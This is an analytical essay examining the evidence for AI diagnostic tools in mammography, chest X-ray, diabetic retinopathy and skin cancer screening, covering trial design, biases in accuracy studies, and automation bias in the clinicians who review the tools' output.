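*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a large German study in which software from the Berlin company Vara tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations (57%) as normal. Radiologists still read the tagged ones and found 45 cancers, about 1 per 5,800 examinations.

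The software also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists when they cleared an examination it had rated highly suspicious and required them to reconsider. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the AI group, while radiologists found 20 cancers in that group's tagged examinations.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Cancer detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study, and 15% fewer women would have been called back for more tests. That is an impressive result for the system as a whole, but the extra cancers would have been found because of the safety net. Using both the safety net and the readers would have found the most cancers.

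The 45 cancers are also a minimum, because any that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear only in later follow-up. Radiologists using Vara's viewer could see the "normal" tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations when at least one of the two used the viewer, and 2.3 when neither did. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so other differences may explain the gap, but it is also what we would expect if the tag made them look less carefully.

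### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, signs off chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and passes all others to a radiologist. Sectra's *Oxipit*, a page from the Swedish company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, dates ChestLink's European certification for autonomous use to 2022. A clinic in Kaunas installed it for required health checks of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. This setting suits the tool because most people who come for such checks are presumably healthy.

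The share of ChestLink's "normal" results that are wrong can vary widely by setting. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues ran it on 9,579 past X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland (*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, 2022). It called 1,701 of them normal, and 9 of those results (0.5%) were wrong. Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it on 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, where 72% of X-rays were abnormal (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*). It called 130 X-rays normal, and 10 of those results (7.7%) were wrong, although only one of the ten X-rays had a critical finding. ChestLink's sensitivity was above 99% in both studies.

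The two studies also counted errors differently. In Oulu, the original radiologists had reported some abnormality in 156 of the X-rays that ChestLink called normal, which would make the error rate 9%. Two radiologists on the research team then reviewed those images and judged 147 of the findings to be insignificant or over-diagnosed, such as healed rib fractures. They also counted anything visible only from the side as insignificant, because the software did not yet analyse side views. The remaining nine were slightly enlarged hearts, faint cloudy areas and a little fluid around a lung.

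Dismissing a healed rib fracture is reasonable, but the error rate depends heavily on what counts as normal. The researchers had no CT scans or later records to settle the doubtful cases, and one of them worked for Oxipit. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British comparison of 82,761 X-rays. ChestLink and the clinicians both classified 9,821 of them as normal. ChestLink also classified as normal 426 X-rays that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and the researchers considered 15 of those disagreements clinically significant.

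In the Danish study, radiologists' routine reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones, compared with 99.1% and 99.8% for ChestLink. But ChestLink's task was easier because it could refer every doubtful case to someone else, and a radiologist who did the same would also miss very little. ChestLink cleared just 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study.

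Clearing more X-rays means accepting more misses. In a later Danish study of a commercial AI tool, reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, the software could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1% of the ones that mattered, or 52.7% while missing 2%. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, the radiologists missed fewer critical findings, a difference that would not show up in a count that treats all misses alike. Plesner attributed the difference to radiologists taking the patient's circumstances into account, which the software does not do.

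### A certificate for clearing mammograms

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its breast-screening software had received European certification for what it calls autonomous triage. The software may report an examination as normal without a radiologist reading it, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest. The certificate covers organised screening of the general population. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate does not cover women who come in with symptoms, among whom cancer would be more common and a wrong "normal" more likely.

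Vara presents PRAIM as important evidence, but radiologists in that study read every examination. The study only calculated what would have happened if examinations had been left unread. The Next Web makes the same objection and adds that Vara has not named the body that assessed the software. Vara may have given that body unpublished evidence.

Vara addresses the risk mainly with a monitoring system called ATMON. According to a post by Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, it tracks each site's threshold setting, X-ray equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these move outside set limits. Muff does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately, and says the certificate makes wider research on it possible.

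A new X-ray machine or a sudden jump in the share of examinations that the software clears should show up quickly, but a small rise in missed cancers may not. The typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months and would have found about 250 cancers at the study's average rate. That number would commonly vary by 16 in either direction by chance, so a site could miss 15 cancers because of wrong "normal" answers without its detection rate looking unusual. The interval cancers would reveal the problem, but only up to two years later.

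### Should anyone read the "normal" ones?

The best argument for removing the reader is that reading these images takes a lot of scarce time and finds very few cancers. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal. Twenty had cancer, so about 99% of those recalls were false alarms. If both radiologists took the average 39 seconds over each tagged examination, they spent roughly 170 hours reading for every cancer they found. They could spend that time on harder cases or on patients who are still waiting. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, and any cancer visible on them goes unreported during that time.

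The evidence a tool needs also depends on what it replaces. Many people with diabetes had no eye exam before automated screening, so a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may be no worse off. Women in a European screening programme already have two radiologists read their mammograms. If software clears a cancer that one of them would have seen, the switch to software has delayed the diagnosis. A "normal" result that no one checks therefore needs stronger evidence in breast screening than in a clinic where the alternative is no test.

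Nash and colleagues favour cautious adoption for chest X-rays, but they raise several problems. A radiologist can consider why the patient came. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that analyses only the image can't recommend one. UK rules currently prevent autonomous reporting by requiring a person to sign each report. Patients may not want it either. In a survey the researchers cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

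Removing the normal images would also leave radiologists with difficult cases all day, which could tire them and lead to more errors. They might lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like, and trainees might never acquire it.

The hardest problem is finding errors in X-rays that nobody reads, because hospitals find many reporting errors by comparing one reading with another. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software clears. The sample would have to be large. If the software makes a clinically significant error in 0.15% of the X-rays it clears, about the rate in the British ChestLink comparison, radiologists who check 500 of them have almost an even chance of finding no such error. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.15%, they would have to check about 2,000 and find no errors. A hospital where the software clears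 10,000 X-rays a year would still have to read a fifth of them, though this would also give its radiologists and trainees a steady supply of normal images.

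## Testing a yes-or-no tool before it is used

Premise 3 is that someone has measured a tool's error rates under the conditions in which it will be used. IDx-DR is used in ordinary clinics whose staff have little experience photographing eyes. It caught 87% of retinopathy cases in those clinics, whereas a nearly identical version had caught 97% in a laboratory test.

### The IDx-DR trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites across the United States. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The staff who operated the camera had to attest that they had never photographed an eye. They received four hours of training at the start and none after that.

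After the photographs for the software were taken, a professional photographer took a more detailed set with a different camera. These covered more than twice as much of the retina and were taken in stereo pairs to show depth. A scan also measured the retina's thickness. Three experienced graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin then judged each set of photographs, and the majority decided. The photographers and graders did not know the software's results. A grader who knew that the software had flagged a patient might have looked harder for disease, which would have made the software seem more accurate than it was.

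A trial needs enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy, a practice called enrichment. Of the 819 people in the main analysis, 319 joined this way. Among those 319, 32% had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the other 500.

Based on the counts given earlier, sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198 people with the disease) and specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621 people without it). The researchers calculated the official results from these counts with a statistical model they had chosen in advance, which gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Specificity rose because the model corrected for the enrichment.

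Both results exceeded the targets that the researchers had set in advance after discussions with the FDA, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. To pass the formal statistical test, the data only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which they did. They did not rule out a sensitivity below 85%, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%.

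That interval is wide because sensitivity depends only on the 198 people with the disease. If *p* is the observed sensitivity and *n* the number of people with the disease, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.874 and *n* = 198, this gives 87.4% plus or minus 4.6 points, or about 83% to 92%. The software may therefore miss between one case in 12 and one in six. Halving the interval would require four times as many people with the disease, about 800. The researchers would have had to examine about 4,000 people to find that many, at the disease rate among participants who joined without enrichment.

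The misses were mostly less serious cases. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, so only one of its 25 misses was in this group. When the researchers also counted swelling that appeared only on the thickness scan, the software flagged 47 of 51. These results support the argument that a later screening can catch most of the misses in time more strongly than the overall sensitivity of 87% does. But the numbers are small, and the confidence interval for 37 of 38 extends down to 86%.

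The main analysis left out the people without a result and another 40 who had no usable grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. Even under this extreme assumption, the whole interval is above the 75% that the trial had to rule out, but it is also below 85%.

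Eye specialists might not do better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye with a handheld lens caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough. If the lower figures are typical, a specialist who relies on that examination alone may also dismiss some of the software's correct referrals.

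### Why the laboratory figure was higher

Abràmoff and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop from 97%. First, experts in the laboratory had determined the right answers from the same photographs that the software analysed, so disease outside the frame counted as absent, whereas the graders in the trial had wider and better images than the software. Second, the software in the trial had to work with photographs taken by novices. Third, the trial took people as they came to the clinic, apart from the enrichment, while laboratory collections tend to contain clearer cases.

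The choice of reference standard alone can substantially change a tool's measured sensitivity. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial of a successor to IDx-DR, which used a cheaper handheld camera, on 626 people. The software identified 97.3% of the eyes that experts considered diseased when they graded the handheld photographs. When the researchers compared the same answers with gradings of the wide, detailed images, sensitivity was 79.6%.

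The experts did even worse with the handheld photographs, catching only 67.2% of the diseased eyes. The handheld camera captures a smaller area at lower contrast, so its photographs can leave out damage. The software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and the experts also missed all 14. A comparison based only on the handheld photographs would not have counted any of those 14 as a miss. The software's sensitivity falls to 64.5% if the eyes it could not read also count as errors.

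The researchers defend the handheld system's lower sensitivity by pointing out that more clinics could afford the camera. They calculate that it would find more cases overall than the desktop system if it reached at least 7% more patients. This is a good argument where the alternative is no test, but a much weaker one for a clinic that could use either camera.

### Newer eye trials with higher scores

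*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph of each eye. Their design closely follows that of the IDx-DR trial, with novice operators, professional photographs for comparison and three graders who did not know the software's results. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

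| Trial | Camera | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of "yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) | 60% |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) | 68% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) | 53% |

The software gave a result for 99% of participants, compared with 96% for IDx-DR. About 90% of participants did not need eye drops, compared with 76% for IDx-DR. These are practical advantages, since unreadable photographs and eye drops both slow a clinic down.

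The evidence for higher sensitivity is weaker. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues compare their 93% with the 87% for IDx-DR on the same desktop camera. But only 12.3% of people in AEYE-1 had the disease, and the 93% corresponds to 53 of 57 cases, compared with 173 of 198 for IDx-DR. The gap of about six points could easily be due to chance or to differences between the patients. Researchers would have to run both products on the same people to settle the question.

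The three trials are also not fully independent. All 317 participants in AEYE-2 came from AEYE-1 and were photographed again with a second camera, so the total of "over 1,200" patients counts them twice. Fewer than 900 different people took part. The researchers had set goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and the intervals for sensitivity with the handheld camera extend below 82%. Most of the authors work for AEYE Health, and the data are proprietary. IDx also paid for its own trial, though it hired outside contractors to manage the data and prevent the company from accessing the software.

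A "yes" was correct less often in AEYE-1 (60%) than in the IDx-DR trial (73%), but only because fewer of AEYE-1's participants had the disease.

### How the choice of patients can distort a test

Spectrum bias occurs when the people in a study are easier or harder to classify than the people the tool will be used on in practice. For example, the IDx-DR software flagged 97% of people with sight-threatening disease (37 of 38) and 85% of the others with more than mild retinopathy (136 of 160). If a study took its cases from a hospital eye clinic where 80% of them were sight-threatening, the same software would flag about 95% of the cases (0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 85%).

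Enrichment can introduce this bias on purpose or by accident. Abràmoff and colleagues planned to correct specificity but not sensitivity. If the people they recruited for high blood sugar had more advanced retinopathy than other patients with the disease, the 87% sensitivity is slightly higher than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

A tool's measured specificity also depends on which disease-free cases it is tested on. According to the FDA summary of DermaSensor that Innolitics reproduces, the developers estimated the device's specificity on two groups of skin patches before the main trial. The device cleared 33% of the harmless patches that doctors had left alone but only 21% of those they had biopsied, which tend to look more like cancer.

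Verification bias occurs when the tool's answer affects who gets the reference test. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. It flags 80 of them, along with 90 healthy people. The researchers give the reference test to everyone the tool flagged, but to only one in ten of those it cleared.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all tested | 80 | 90 |
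| Cleared, everyone | 20 | 810 |
| Cleared, the tenth who are tested | 2 | 81 |

The tool's true sensitivity is 80 of 100, or 80%. If the researchers count only the people they tested, it appears to be 80 of 82, or 98%, because 18 of the 20 people the tool missed were not tested. Specificity appears to fall from its true value of 90% to 47%. The tuberculosis project in Manila had the same problem.

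The IDx-DR trial avoided this bias by giving everyone the professional photographs, which are harmless. For skin cancer, the reference test is a biopsy, and researchers cannot biopsy every mole on every volunteer. Some studies of DermaSensor have biopsied everything in a narrow group of suspicious patches, while others have studied a broader group and left many of the device's answers unchecked.

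### DermaSensor and the patches that doctors already suspected

DERM-SUCCESS, the main DermaSensor trial, took the narrow approach. It enrolled patients with skin patches that their primary care doctors suspected were cancer, and ran from August 2020 to December 2021 at 18 clinics in the United States and 4 in Australia (Merry, Croghan and colleagues, 2025, *Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Skin Lesions*). According to the FDA summary, 30 doctors scanned 1,579 patches on 1,005 people without seeing the device's results. They biopsied every patch, and two to five specialists examined each sample.

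The laboratory classified 224 patches as cancers or high-risk moles. The device flagged 214 of these, a sensitivity of 95.5%, but cleared only 281 of the 1,355 harmless patches, a specificity of 20.7%. The doctors' own judgement had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%.

A doctor could also catch 95.5% of cancers by referring nearly everyone. Doctors who did this would have an estimated specificity of only 9.0%, according to the FDA summary. At that sensitivity, the device is therefore better than the doctors at telling harmless patches from dangerous ones, though by less than the gap in sensitivity alone suggests.

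Before the scan, the average risk that a patch was a cancer or high-risk mole was 14.2%. After an answer of "Investigate Further", the risk was 16.6%, so a doctor learns very little from this answer beyond the original suspicion. "Monitor" is more informative because it lowers the risk to 3.4%, but one in 29 patches with that answer still needs treatment. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 8% of "Monitor" answers would be wrong in a clinic where 30% of the patches were cancers.

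The ten misses were also more serious than the overall sensitivity suggests. Five were melanomas, the type most likely to spread and kill. The others were one highly abnormal mole and four cancers of the two more common types. The device caught 24 of 29 melanomas (83%, confidence interval 64% to 94%). It caught a much higher share of the more common cancers, which raises the overall sensitivity. The device is authorised only for patients aged 40 and over, and in that group it caught 37 of 41 melanomas and severely abnormal moles.

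Hardly any of this evidence comes from people with dark skin. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024) reports that 97.1% of the participants were white, and that the FDA required more testing in underrepresented groups after authorisation. Among participants with the three darkest skin types on the trial's six-point scale, the device caught 10 of 12 melanomas and severely abnormal moles, and the doctors caught 8. This is mildly encouraging, but 12 cases are too few to establish the device's sensitivity in this group.

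Venkatesh and colleagues also worry about false alarms. MelaFind, an earlier skin device for dermatologists, had a specificity of about 10%, and the resulting unnecessary biopsies were among the reasons it left the market.

Because a doctor had already picked out each patch of skin, DERM-SUCCESS cannot show how the device would perform on moles that doctors overlook. This selection matches the authorised use, which excludes screening, but the gap in evidence would become a problem if a clinic began scanning all of a patient's moles.

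In *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device*, Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025) scanned 150 skin patches that patients themselves had noticed. The device flagged all 22 known cancers (100% sensitivity) and cleared 12 of the other 128 patches with a "Monitor" result (9.4% specificity). But dermatologists biopsied only 66 of the 150 patches. The researchers counted the other 84 as harmless because a dermatologist had thought so, and they acknowledge the bias this creates. Nine of the 12 cleared patches were among those 84. Even if the dermatologists were right about all of them, flagging 22 out of 22 cancers is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 85%.

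Where a biopsy is not justified, one compromise is to use a stronger substitute than one doctor's opinion. *Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Patient-Selected Lesions Concerning for Skin Cancer*, by Tepedino, Baltazar and colleagues, studied skin patches that worried patients in primary care. It compared the device's results with either a laboratory result or the verdict of three dermatologists who examined detailed photographs. A panel is less likely than one doctor to overlook a cancer, but its members may all miss one that looks harmless.

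### Reader studies test the doctor and the tool together

DermaSensor only advises a doctor, so its accuracy alone does not determine what happens to the patient. A reader study tests the doctor and the tool together. Researchers show doctors cases with known answers, ask for a decision on each with and without the tool's output, and compare the results.

The FDA considered three such studies of DermaSensor. In each, primary care doctors looked at pictures of patches of skin and chose "refer" or "do not refer".

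| Study | Doctors | Sensitivity without and with the device | Specificity without and with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cancers | 108 | 82.0% → 91.4% | 44.2% → 32.4% |
| Mainly pigmented patches | 77 | 80.5% → 86.3% | 45.7% → 35.1% |
| Suspected melanoma | 118 | 73.7% → 81.8% | 44.2% → 38.6% |

In every study, the doctors caught more cancers with the device but also referred more harmless patches, partly because their threshold for referral was lower. To check whether their judgement also improved, researchers use the area under the curve, which is the chance that a doctor rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless patch. A doctor guessing at random would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. With the device, the doctors became modestly better at telling the patches apart, and the area rose from 0.708 to 0.762 in the first study,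 from 0.702 to 0.717 in the second and from 0.630 to 0.671 in the third.

The second study also helps show how often a wrong "Monitor" leads a doctor to drop a needed referral. Doctors who had correctly decided to refer a patient changed their decision 49 times after seeing the device's answer. They changed a wrong "do not refer" to a correct "refer" 248 times, so the device helped about five times as often as it harmed.

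Half the patches in the first study were cancers, a far higher share than a doctor would normally see. If its results held for 1,000 patches with the 14.2% cancer rate from DERM-SUCCESS, the device would lead to about 13 more correct referrals and 101 more needless ones, or nearly eight needless referrals for each extra cancer referred. If only 5% of the patches were cancers, the ratio would be about 24 to one. Under the threshold rule, whether the extra referrals are worthwhile depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a wasted appointment.

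Another weakness of reader studies is that doctors may behave differently when no patient is waiting. They know they are taking part in a test, and they cannot feel the patch or ask how long it has been there. They may also pay more attention to a new device than to one they have used for a year. The published version of the first study, *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (2025), reports that high confidence in referral decisions rose from 36.8% to 53.4% when doctors had the device's output. That rise is large given the modest gain in accuracy, and it could make wrong decisions harder to correct.

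### What accuracy trials leave out

None of these trials measured whether patients kept their sight or survived cancer. A tool can be accurate without improving anyone's health if the disease it finds would never have caused harm, if treatment does not work, or if patients never receive it.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and 12 to published results. Three devices had a trial whose main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy, and about three-quarters had fewer than 500 participants. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614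 devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (The Medical Futurist, 2026).

The study's title is stronger than its method supports. The researchers found the trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries of each device, and some summaries were not available in full. Trials that began after authorisation would often be missing from them. The researchers also classified each trial by its main outcome. The Houston stroke trial recorded deaths and disability, but its main outcome was time to treatment, so it would not count among the three. The number of devices with some evidence on patient outcomes is therefore probably higher than three, though it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

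Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may be common to medical devices in general. Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier product, which usually does not require a new trial. IDx-DR and DermaSensor had no earlier equivalent, so their makers had to provide more evidence. Their trials are therefore better evidence than a typical AI device has.

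Manufacturers can argue that outcome trials are too slow for software, because the company may have replaced the tested version by the time a trial ends. Abulibdeh and colleagues also recognise this difficulty. Such trials can also be very large. Suppose 1% of patients would lose much of their sight within three years, and a screening tool would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 9,400 people in two equal groups, more than ten times as many as took part in the IDx-DR trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials of at least 2,000 people after a device reaches the market. This would avoid delaying the device's release, but 2,000 people would often be too few to test a screening tool.

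A stronger reply is that accuracy is enough where other research has shown that treatment works. If trials have shown that treating a certain stage of disease saves sight, a new tool only has to find people at that stage. Nobody expects a new outcome trial for every improved blood test. The argument fits diabetic retinopathy well. The 2024 trial paper by Abràmoff and colleagues puts the risk of progressing to the most advanced stage within three years at about 18.5% for untreated patients with more than mild disease, and below 1.8% for those with mild disease or none. The graders' categories therefore distinguish people who need care from those who can wait.

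But those risks apply to patients whom the graders classified correctly, and the software misclassifies some of them. The argument also holds only if the tool finds the same kind of disease that the treatment trials studied. A more sensitive cancer test may find extra tumours that are smaller or grow more slowly, and treating those may bring less benefit. Jaklitsch and colleagues say only that early detection of skin cancer "holds promise" for reducing deaths, which is weaker support than there is for retinopathy. Even for retinopathy, accuracy is enough only if the people the tool flags then see a specialist.

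## When human review corrects the machine and when it does not

Premise 4 is that the person who follows up can detect the tool's errors and overrule them. A specialist who sees a flagged patient can cancel a mistaken referral, but can also dismiss a correct one. To test the premise, we have to count how often reviewers do each.

### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Suppose a reviewer examines every "yes", catches a share *c* of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses a share *d* of the true cases. Then

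false alarms acted on = false alarms raised × (1 − *c*),

cases found = cases flagged × (1 − *d*).

In the invented example of 1,000 people, the tool flagged 90 people with the disease and 180 without it. If the reviewer overturns 80% of the false alarms (*c*) and 10% of the correct flags (*d*), 36 false alarms and 81 cases remain. A "yes" that the reviewer upholds is correct 69% of the time, up from 33% before review, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. Reviewing only the "yes" answers cannot raise sensitivity, because the reviewer never sees the 10 people with the disease whom the tool cleared. The review removes 144 false alarms and loses 9 cases, which is worthwhile unless a missed case is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

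If the reviewer always agrees with the tool, *c* and *d* are both zero and the review changes nothing. If the reviewer dismisses flags at random, *c* equals *d*, and the remaining "yes" answers are no more reliable than before. Review makes them more reliable only when *c* is greater than *d*. A high override rate therefore does not prove that the reviewers are doing a good job.

### Four conditions for a real check

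For *c* to be well above *d*, a reviewer needs evidence beyond the tool's answer, the skill to judge it, enough time, and the authority to overrule the tool without penalty. A reviewer who sees only the word "refer" can do little except agree or guess. The primary care clinicians who approved referrals in the EyeArt trial often felt they lacked the skill.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. People probably also rely more on the tool when they are short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI system as its answers become harder to verify.

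Authority affects how people see their role. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one. Formal authority may also be hard to use, for instance if a reviewer has to justify every disagreement to a manager.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. The last two are useful additions because a tired or unmotivated reviewer may meet every other condition and still approve whatever appears on the screen.

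The conditions are harder to meet for some tasks than for others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks: taking over when the system reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either the person or the system could alone. A clinic that refers everyone who gets "no result" only has to take over. Premise 4 requires people to detect errors, which is harder because the tool gives wrong answers in the same form as right ones.

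### Examining the patient or looking again at the picture

Some follow-up is a fresh examination that produces evidence the tool did not have, such as an ophthalmologist's exam after an eye referral or a sputum test after a suspicious chest X-ray. Other follow-up is a second look, in which a person studies the same data, often with the tool's answer in view. A radiologist does this when reading a mammogram that software has already marked, as does a caseworker reading the file behind a risk score.

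A fresh examination can still miss disease. In the studies mentioned earlier, ophthalmologists with a handheld lens caught between 33% and 73% of retinopathy cases. If they relied on that examination alone to confirm referrals from IDx-DR, *d* would be between 27% and 67%, and the combined sensitivity would fall from 87% to between 29% and 64%. The real loss is probably smaller, because a doctor who knows that the software found disease may look harder or order a scan, which helps the patient when the software is right.

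Reviewers may also distrust a tool too much. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 54,991 women, radiologists discussed flagged mammograms and decided which women to recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged only by the software. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. For every 1,000 women flagged, this means radiologists found about 5 cancers from 142 recalls in the first group and about 10 cancers from 46 recalls in the second.

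Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* attributes these figures to a lack of trust in the software. That is plausible, but the figures do not establish *d*. Radiologists who recall only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a large share of them, even if they were right to dismiss the rest. The researchers planned to check for interval cancers among the women whose flags the radiologists had dismissed.

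### Why the two error rates do not multiply

Suppose software misses 20 of 100 cancers, and radiologists working alone catch 85% of all cancers. Both would miss only 3 cancers (20 × 15%) if the cancers the software missed were no harder for radiologists to find than any others, and if the software's answer did not influence the radiologists.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Ten experienced readers from the English breast-screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with AI prompts six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

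A sensitivity of 71% would leave about 6 of the 20 cancers in the example undetected, and a sensitivity of 39% would leave about 12. Multiplying the separate error rates predicted that 3 would be missed. The software was most likely to mislead readers on the cases where it needed correction, so testing readers without the software does not show how well they will correct it.

The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Every reader did the session without AI first, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than in ordinary screening. Readers may also behave differently when two-thirds of the mammograms show cancer than in ordinary screening, where they know most women are healthy. The eye-tracking results are consistent with readers searching less carefully, but the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second.

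False alarms showed the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the software had marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so *c* went up. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. The software had scored its marks on that image 35 and 10 out of 100, and the readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

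Even so, in both sessions the readers wrongly flagged most of these normal mammograms, as the software had. Multiplying the two error rates would overstate safety here, even without automation bias, because the readers and the software make similar mistakes.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

An early experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a much stronger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

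| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which suggests that *c* can also drop when the machine raises a false alarm. But Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving their ratings rather than wrong ones worsening them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

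Researchers in Milan tested subtler errors by secretly moving 30% of an AI tool's ratings by one category. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms on their own, then with the ratings, and then with the ratings and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the software, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. According to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the altered cases without heatmaps and about 17% with them. The heatmaps may not explain all of the improvement, because the radiologists were by then reading the same images for the third time.

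Doctors also follow wrong advice when it comes as text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

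Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Because no group worked alone, it cannot show whether the physicians who received flawed advice did worse than they would have done unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely.

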